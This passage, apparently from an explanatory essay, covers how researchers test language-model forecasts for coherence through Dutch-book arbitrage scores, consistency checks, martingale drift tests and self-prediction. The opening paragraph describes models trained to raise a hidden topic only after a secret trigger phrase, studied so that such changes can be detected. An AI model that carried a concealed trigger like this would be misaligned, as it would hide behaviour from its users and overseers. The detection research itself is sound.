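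In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained each model to bring up a hidden topic only after a secret phrase. When they asked the models what topic they had been trained on, the answers scored 1.21 on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on 4,660 altered models with known topics. Adding it to 100 new altered models raised the score to 4.76. An adapter trained for this task was useless for another, in which the model had to state the headline behind a set of news stories. So the altered models contained information about how they had changed, but someone outside had to know roughly what kind of change to look for.

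### Predicting a change before it happens

Some models can forecast the effects of training on other models. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave models the early part of a training run and a description of a change to the code. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs by how well the trained models would predict text, but the test didn't cover what those models would believe. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) comes closer to that, because it asks a model to read a dataset and predict how training on it would change another model, including its factual beliefs.

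None of these experiments measures self-distrust directly. Slocum and colleagues came closest by warning a model about false training, but they did so when it already held the false belief, and reflection concerns what the model thinks beforehand. Researchers could test this by asking a model for its credence in many claims, first unconditionally and then on the supposition that training will leave it 90 percent confident. They could then train copies of the model, some on accurate documents and some on false ones, and count how many of the claims that reached 90 percent were true. In the drug example, a model that understood its situation would give a conditional credence of 0.33.

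Training a model to predict its later beliefs more accurately could itself change those beliefs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar problem with behaviour. Models trained to predict how readily they would agree with a user became better at it, but the training also changed how readily they agreed. Researchers would therefore have to compare the model's predictions with the beliefs it holds after this training.

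## Testing language model forecasts for arbitrage

Comparing a model's predictions with the beliefs it later forms requires some control over its training. A simpler test uses only the model's current probabilities. It checks whether a bettor could use them to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, so the test can be run before the outcomes are known.

### The largest guaranteed gain

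Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this idea into a score in four steps:

1. Choose a list of events with clear logical relations, such as "the stock will rise" and "the stock won't rise".
2. Ask the model for the probability of each event, in a new session each time so that it can't see its other answers.
3. List every outcome that makes a difference to which events happen.
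4. Treat the probabilities as prices, and find the bets that win the most in their worst outcome.

The last step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Write pᵢ for the model's probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys bᵢ dollar tickets on event i, or sells them if bᵢ is negative. The arbitrage profit is then

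max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the limit on the total stake, the bettor could multiply his winnings just by betting more. Nora's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.1, because he can sell her half a ticket on each for a total of 60 cents and will pay out 50 cents whether or not it rains.

The same number measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. It equals

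min over coherent forecasts q of [ max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ]

which is the smallest ε such that someone could make all the probabilities coherent by changing each of them by at most ε. To see why the profit can't exceed this distance, suppose some coherent forecast is within one cent of the model's price for every event. By that forecast's probabilities, no ticket is mispriced by more than a cent, so a dollar's worth of tickets gains at most a cent on average. A guaranteed gain can't be larger than an average one. The minimax theorem gives the converse, that the bettor can always win the full distance.

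In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the tickets he bought pays him what he owes on the one he sold. Otherwise nobody owes anything. Either way he keeps 1.113 cents, an arbitrage profit of 0.01113. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount would make the three consistent.

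### Ten consistency checks

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane were already measuring incoherence by the size of the guaranteed loss in 2002. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, proposed an arbitrage score for language models. They tested forecasters against ten rules that coherent probabilities obey, including:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not-A) = 1
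- Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B
- Conditional: P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A & B)
- Expected evidence: P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B)

The expected evidence check applies the averaging result from Nora's pressure test. But here the model states all four probabilities today, so the check doesn't test what the model would believe after learning B.

Their bettor trades with a market maker that raises a ticket's price as he buys. If he moves the price of a ticket from p to p′, he gains log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The score is the most he can guarantee. For a model that gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation, it works out as

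−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) each have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both. The logarithmic score is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Paleka and colleagues' second measure, which they call frequentist, is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Her reports would be slightly inconsistent by chance, so the measure is how many standard deviations a model's answers are from what such noise would produce.

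A check counted as failed if the first measure reached 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58 percent of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets.

They then compared these scores with accuracy on questions that had already resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Models that did well on the conditional check also tended to be accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on the news questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and some of the correlation may arise because stronger models do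 better at both tasks.

If more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program prompts a model with some logically related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that a bettor would trade towards, and reports the probability for the original question. With GPT-4o-mini, the program's forecasts became more consistent on the rules it applied, but not reliably on other rules, and their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

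The program wasn't automatically consistent even on the rule it used to adjust its forecasts. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The program averages the first two when asked the original question and the last two when asked the paraphrase, so its answers of 0.55 and 0.65 are as far apart as the model's were. Repeating the procedure on its own output helped, but each repetition requires asking the model many more questions.

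### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

Paleka and colleagues checked one rule at a time, while the linear program tests all the requirements that coherence places on a given list of events. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to stock returns on 50 trading days in late 2025, with two stocks for each day. They showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and they asked about all 14. The study took 365,100 elicitations.

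They ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.002067, and the profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding answers to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005.

None of the other 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better. The worst was Mistral Small 3.2, with a mean of 0.1994, so making its answers coherent would have required changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but the accuracy and coherence rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.9143. Some models may have been trained on news from after the forecast dates, which would affect their accuracy scores but not the validity of their coherence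 scores.

Coherence was harder to maintain when events had more connections. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added the 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.00244 on average. The longer list could explain some of this increase, because adding events can't reduce the profit available to a bettor. But they also compared lists of the same length, and the arbitrage profit was 0.00097 higher when the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events than when they didn't.

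Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had larger effects, in some cases raising the profit tenfold. The largest came from a user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and from one expressing optimism about the stock. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent, or a morning coffee, raised the score significantly. A remark can influence the model without making its forecasts incoherent. If optimism raised the probability of a gain and lowered the probability of a loss by the same amount, the change would give a bettor nothing to exploit. But a model that moves its answer towards 70 percent both for an event and for its negation will give probabilities that add up to more than 1.

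Most of the incoherence was systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only a little. Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. The model can evidently give consistent forecasts when the questions appear together, but users who ask them in separate sessions would still get inconsistent ones.

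Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Nobody can score the accuracy of those forecasts yet.

### Training for accuracy and repairing the answers

Training a model to forecast accurately may also make its forecasts more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded it for correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not for consistency. The main text reports improvements of 44 percent on Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure and 19 percent on the frequentist one, but the appendix gives overall improvements of 15 and 4 percent. Training for accuracy therefore helped somewhat overall, but not on every rule. On the arbitrage measure,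 scores for "and" questions improved by 75 percent, while those for negation, the simplest rule, got 46 percent worse.

Another approach is to replace the model's probabilities afterwards with the coherent set that requires the smallest total squared change. This lowers the total squared error whatever the outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this known result to partial forms of coherence. But individual forecasts can become less accurate. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The correction sets both to 0.45. If the right probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, the correction would improve the second forecast but introduce an error into the first.

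Yuan and colleagues tried to use the reasoning behind each forecast to work out which one to change. GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave a probability and its reasoning for each question. Another model wrote related questions, making groups of about seven. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a whole group and revise all its probabilities. The training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts. They tested the model on 1,587 later questions from the benchmark ForecastBench.

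| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must add up to 1" | Change in violations of "A implies B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues' full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Smallest correction to coherence | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the group consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
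| Full method without the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

The original forecasts improved most when the smaller model could read the reasoning. Removing the consistency penalty did not significantly change accuracy, so the penalty seems to have improved consistency but not accuracy. GPT-5.1 became perfectly consistent when told to, but also less accurate. Yuan and colleagues' method handles only small groups and three kinds of logical relation, and someone has to supply the relations.

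### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy instead trains a model against the bettor himself. He expected trouble mainly when a user asks the same question in different ways, because of how language models learn. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 60 percent of the formal texts and 40 percent of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of text will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one. A bettor can buy a ticket in the informal context for 40 cents and sell it in the formal one for 60. More data won't remove this gap, because the model is predicting the text correctly. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, so a model answering a question should give the same probability in both contexts.

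He tested four small models and found little incoherence within a single question format. The median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 he had set in advance as the minimum for continuing the project. He treated the test as failed and then compared answers across formats. Asking the same thing as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question allowed a mean profit of 0.151 against the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.064 against the 7B version.

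He then trained the smallest model on facts, adding a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make using only two prices at a time. In the first experiment, the median profit on negations fell from 0.331 with ordinary training to 0.003. However, half of the runs achieved this by sacrificing accuracy. In some, the model gave everything a probability near 0.5, and in others it gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but did not match the facts.

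Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts mostly solved this. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for ordinary training, and the mean profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. The model answered 84.8 percent of new factual questions correctly, slightly more than the 83.2 percent without the bettor. The accuracy penalty explains part of the improvement on negations, because it reduced the profit to 0.118 even without the bettor. It did not reduce differences between formats, so that improvement came from the bettor.

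The results were less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one run in four collapsed on the factual questions. Different settings avoided this in a small follow-up. Dragonevskiy found that the untrained 7B model was nearly certain of most of its answers. Its low scores within a format may come from overconfidence, since answers of 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation are coherent whether or not the claim is true. He is the paper's only author, no outside expert has reviewed it, and the only evidence that he set the thresholds in advance is his own records. The questions came from fixed templates, so it is unclear whether the training would help with ordinary conversation.

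### What a low score leaves open

The collapsed runs illustrate a general weakness of the measure. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. They warn that a model might learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better, and suggest having an adversary choose the checks it expects the model to fail.

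A score of zero also rules out arbitrage only on the listed events. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 chance that Ann and Bob will vote differently in a yes-or-no ballot, and the same for Bob and Carl and for Ann and Carl. Any two of these probabilities are coherent together, so a list with only two of the pairs would score zero. But at most two of the three pairs can disagree. A bettor who sells tickets on all three pairs for $0.90 each, with each ticket paying $1 if that pair disagrees, collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

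The score is also based on responses, which Andrews and Sarkar say may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. GPT-OSS-120B gives different numbers when it is given all 14 questions together than when it is given them separately, and neither set is obviously what it believes. This may not matter much to someone who relies on the answers, because contradictory numbers are a poor guide to action whatever produced them.

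### Fixed bets and bounded traders

The bettor in these tests has less freedom than the bounded traders in logical induction, although he may need more computing power. Checking a list of claims for full coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every long list. Dragonevskiy therefore limits his bettor to k related claims at a time, and for any fixed k the check takes polynomial time. The bettor needs only two claims to exploit a model whose forecasts for a claim and its negation conflict, but he needs three claims to find the fault in the three votes.

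| | Linear program | Dragonevskiy's bettor | Bounded trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What he may bet on | A fixed list of events | At most k related claims | Any sentences his program can write down |
| When | Once | Once | Every day, without end |
| Use of outcomes | None | None | Learns them as proofs appear |
| What counts as failure | Any guaranteed gain | A guaranteed gain above ε | Unlimited gains at limited risk |

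A forecaster can therefore do well on one standard and badly on the other. A logical inductor could allow an arbitrage profit of 0.2 every day for its first billion days. The profit available against GPT-OSS-120B is only about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked, but the model's parameters are fixed, so it can't learn from its losses. If it kept making forecasts like these forever, a trader could solve the same small linear program each day, stake a dollar, and collect the next day. The trader's gains would grow without limit, so GPT-OSS-120B would fail the logical induction criterion.

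The traders can also exploit the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150 percent. The linear program finds no arbitrage against her because her prices are consistent with one another. But every day a trader can sell her, for a dollar, a ticket that pays a dollar if the rise happens. He breaks even if it does and gains a dollar if it doesn't, so he can win without limit using only the published returns.

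## Testing whether forecasts change in predictable ways

A model's probabilities could be coherent both before and after it thinks about a question, yet always shift in the same direction. An arbitrage test on either set alone would detect no problem. Researchers have to compare forecasts from different times to find this drift.

A language model's parameters stay fixed between conversations, so its "later self" could be any of these:

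- the same model after more reasoning
- the same model with more evidence in its context, the text it reads before answering
- a later version with different parameters

Getting more evidence is like Nora's pressure test, and doing more reasoning is like working out a digit of pi. A later version is more like a successor, because its forecasts come from different parameters.

### The expected-evidence check

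One of Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks concerns evidence the model might receive. In one of their examples, A is the claim that the space industry's yearly revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and B is the claim that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. The check has four steps:

1. Ask for the probability of A.
2. Ask for the probability of B.
3. Ask for the probability of A supposing B, and again supposing not-B.
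4. Average the two conditional answers, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B, and compare the result with the answer for A.

Suppose the model answers 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.90 for A given B, and 0.30 for A given not-B. Weighted by the probability of B, the two conditional answers average 0.45, which is 0.15 higher than the answer for A. A bettor buys a ticket from the model for 30 cents that pays $1 if A happens. He sells the model two conditional tickets on A, one for 90 cents that he refunds if B doesn't happen and one for 30 cents that he refunds if B does. He is then 60 cents ahead if B happens and breaks even if it doesn't. If he also sells 0.6 of a ticket on B for 15 cents, he is guaranteed a profit of 15 cents.

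OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 47 percent of market questions and 45 percent of questions from news articles, and GPT-4o failed it on 35 percent of questions about events up to 2028. On the frequentist measure, the failure rates were 69, 63 and 50 percent, respectively. That measure allows for the random error of a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times, so a model whose answers vary more than that could fail because of noise alone.

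Paleka and colleagues left out a separate check on updating because they thought the checks with conditional probabilities covered it. But in those checks the model only supposes that B has happened, and its forecast for A may be different once it is told that B did happen. If the forecast was 0.90 supposing B but is only 0.70 after the model reads the news, its score on the check doesn't change. With bets like van Fraassen's, a bettor who foresaw this could guarantee a profit of 0.25 × 20 cents, or 5 cents. Researchers could test for this by adding a fifth step, in which they show the model a report of B and ask about A again.

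### Regressing the change on the earlier forecast

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested what happens when a model reasons for longer. For each of many questions, they recorded a probability x before a step of reasoning and y after it, then fitted the line

y − x = β₀ + β₁x + error

If the average claim holds at every value of x, the slope β₁ is zero apart from chance. A positive slope means high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means forecasts tend to move back towards the middle.

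The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. They also varied the prompt, telling some models to argue only for their existing belief and others to consider that they might be wrong.

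With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for disputed opinions. The prompt partly explains the positive slopes. On forecasting questions, the six models' average slope was 0.062 when the models were told to stick to their belief, 0.031 with no such instruction and 0.018 when they were told to be critical. Debate seems to have removed the positive slopes on these questions, since none of its 18 slopes differed significantly from zero and 12 were negative.

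Suppose the drift is zero at a forecast of 50 percent, and a model posts its forecast as a ticket price after each step. With a slope of 0.037, a 90-cent ticket rises on average by 0.037 × 40, or about 1.5 cents, in the next step. A 60-cent ticket rises by about 0.4 cents, and would reach about 64 cents after ten steps. A trader can profit on average by buying tickets above 50 cents, selling those below, and closing each position after the model's last step. This works even on questions nobody will ever settle. With a slope of 0.103, the trader would earn about 4 cents a step on a 90-cent ticket. Any single trade may lose money, so the trader has to keep stakes small and trade on many questions.

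A positive slope can come from good reasoning as well as stubbornness. If the model's evidence supports 0.7 and it starts at 0.6, good reasoning will move it up. The average claim fails in either case, because the model could have started higher, but only stubbornness makes the later forecast worse. He et al. found that setups with steeper slopes, positive or negative, had less accurate forecasts, even after controlling for the model, prompt and type of reasoning. This supports their interpretation for forecasting, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown the link for paper review.

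A more serious problem is that the models didn't state these probabilities themselves. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability to every step. Its instructions asked for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so some of the drift may come from GPT-4o's judgments. Other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75 to 0.78. Two people each rated about 20 problems, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations show that different readers respond to the reasoning in similar ways, but not that the model doing the reasoning would have given the same probabilities.

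The slope can also miss drift. If every forecast rises by 5 points, β₁ is zero and the whole drift appears in β₀. The slope can also miss a tendency for forecasts that have just risen to rise again, whatever their current level. Wilkinson (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, describes a stricter condition, under which the next forecast should equal the present one on average, given the whole series so far. A bounded trader sees all past prices, so it could profit from patterns that a regression on the latest forecast would miss.

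### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test that uses a whole series of forecasts. It compares the series' movement, which is the sum of the squared changes between successive forecasts, with the drop in uncertainty from the first forecast to the last. The uncertainty of a forecast x is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and zero when x is 0 or 1.

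Take the series 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 1:

| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If each forecast x is the expected value of the next forecast y, the expected squared change and the expected fall from x(1 − x) to y(1 − y) both equal E(y²) − x². The total squared change and the total fall over all steps are therefore equal on average.

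This series moved 0.10 less than a series should on average, but that isn't evidence of a fault. Suppose a flawless forecaster starts at 0.5, moves to 0.9, and then learns the answer. Nine times out of ten the answer is yes, and her movement is 0.16 + 0.01, or 0.17. One time in ten it is no, and her movement is 0.16 + 0.81, or 0.97. The average is 0.25, exactly the uncertainty she removed, but nine series in ten fall short of it. A researcher who looked at only one series would probably conclude that she reacts too little, so the test has to use the average over many series.

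The test is also a trading strategy. For a single step, movement minus reduction works out as

(1 − 2x) × (y − x)

This is what a trader gains by holding 1 − 2x tickets (a negative number means tickets sold) while the price goes from x to y. The trader is betting that prices will return to 50 cents, and the profit is exactly the excess movement. When movement falls short, a trader with the opposite holdings profits. In the series above, the second trader holds nothing at 0.5, loses 4 cents on 0.4 of a ticket bought at 0.7, then gains 6 and 8 cents on the last two steps, for a total of 10 cents. The kind of entrenchment that He and colleagues describe would also produce a shortfall on average, provided forecasts don't drift at 50 percent.

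Researchers can also use a trader's winnings to decide when they have enough evidence. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses a bettor's wealth to detect when new data no longer resemble old data, but it relies on Ville's inequality, which applies to any fair game. In such a game, a bettor who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. So if a trader turns $1 into $20 by betting on drift, the forecasts probably drift. Researchers can check the trader's balance as often as they like without weakening the test.

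### Answering the same question again and again

Falck, Wang and Holmes ran an early test of the martingale property in 2024. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck and colleagues found violations on artificial tasks, such as predicting draws from simple probability distributions, and concluded that language models in general don't learn as Bayesians.

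Kim and colleagues applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same commonsense question many times in a row, adding each answer to its context. Because each question had only a few options, they could read each option's probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

The model's own guesses contain no new evidence about the question, so its average probabilities shouldn't change. But they shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers, then settled. When Kim and colleagues put five independent answers from the same model into the prompt, most of the early drift disappeared. They also report that fine-tuning the model to keep its probabilities steady reduced the drift without making the model less accurate.

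The prompt may be partly responsible, because its sample output contained a mixture of letters, which could encourage the model to vary its answers. Kim and colleagues say their models used the sample only for its layout. They also note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The probability of one option could still rise after some sequences of answers and fall after others without changing the average.

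If a trader can identify which option tends to gain, it can buy a ticket on that option before the first answer and sell it after the fifth. If the price rises from 40 cents to 48 on average, the trader makes an average of 8 cents per ticket. Once the probabilities have settled, the trader has to move on to a new question to keep making a profit.

Some systems allow an exact version of this test. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) studies networks that classify a new case from labelled examples in their context. It adds examples labelled by the network's own predictions and computes the expected change in a forecast. When the added examples differ only in a yes-or-no label, the forecast depends only on how many are labelled yes. Ten added examples therefore give 11 cases to average instead of 1,024 sequences. The average can be computed exactly, so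 any drift can't be sampling noise.

### Later versions

Forecasts can drift between versions of a model, as in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), which compares successive models that estimate patients' risk, starting with one that uses only vital signs. Adding laboratory values and demographic information lowered the average estimate by 0.035 at the first change of model and by 0.030 at the second. Estimates fell on average at every level of predicted risk.

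According to the paper, this isn't incoherence, because the first model couldn't identify low-risk patients and so overestimated risk. But a model that can't tell patients apart can still be right on average if it gives them all the average risk. Missing information alone doesn't explain the drift, so at least one of the models must also have been biased. A trader who sold dollar tickets at the first model's estimates and bought them back at the second's would gain 3.5 cents a ticket, and 3 cents at the next change. But the first model made no prediction about the second, so the drift doesn't show that any reasoner distrusted its later self.

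### Noise, prompts and question sets

Random errors in the first forecast lower the regression slope, because an error that makes the forecast too high makes the change from it too low by the same amount. If independent errors account for a tenth of the variance in first forecasts, the slope will be −0.1 even without any real drift. Such errors can't produce the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, though they could have made those slopes smaller.

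Noise also inflates movement. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, every change adds about 0.005 to the total movement on average. After 50 changes, noise has added about 0.25, which is as much as a forecaster who starts at 0.5 should move in total. Researchers can estimate the error by asking for each forecast several times. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster reduced its violations of the "must add up to 1" rule by 42 percent and of the "A implies B" rule by 53 percent. This suggests that much of its inconsistency was noise.

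A model that posts prices can lose money because its answers are noisy or because they drift. Averaging the answers reduces the noise, but correcting entrenchment requires better reasoning.

The effects of changing the prompt are harder to separate from learning, because a model can receive new evidence only through its prompt. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding a news headline about a company made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of its stock less coherent, even though the headline might have been informative. A careful experiment would also give the model irrelevant text of the same length and measure how much its forecast changed.

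The choice of questions can also create drift. Paleka and colleagues note that most questions written from a news article would resolve as yes, and they altered details in some questions to reduce this bias. Suppose a model's forecasts average 0.5 on a set where 70 percent of the answers are yes. As evidence arrives, the forecasts will rise by up to 20 points on average. A trader who has seen earlier questions from the same source can buy every ticket and make an average of 20 cents on each, but the model may have had no way to know how the questions were chosen. Chandak and colleagues note that each forecasting site favours certain subjects, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket. Forecasts on a hundred questions about one currency in one month may move together, so they provide much less evidence of a general drift than forecasts on a hundred unrelated questions would.

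### Asking a model what it will conclude

He and colleagues measured drift that an outside observer can predict, but they didn't ask the models to predict it. Self-trust concerns the model's own expectation. A direct test would ask the model for a forecast, then for the forecast it expects to give after an hour's reasoning, and then let it reason for the hour.

Suppose the model forecasts 40 percent now and predicts that its forecast in an hour will be 55 percent. With the pair of contracts used against a logical inductor, a trader would gain 15 cents whatever the later forecast is, provided that the model prices both contracts at that forecast when the hour is up. Suppose instead that the model predicts its forecast will stay at 40 percent, but the forecasts of similar models usually rise to 55. The model satisfies the average claim, but its prediction about itself is wrong. A trader can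 then gain 15 cents only on average, by buying the event ticket and waiting for the rise.
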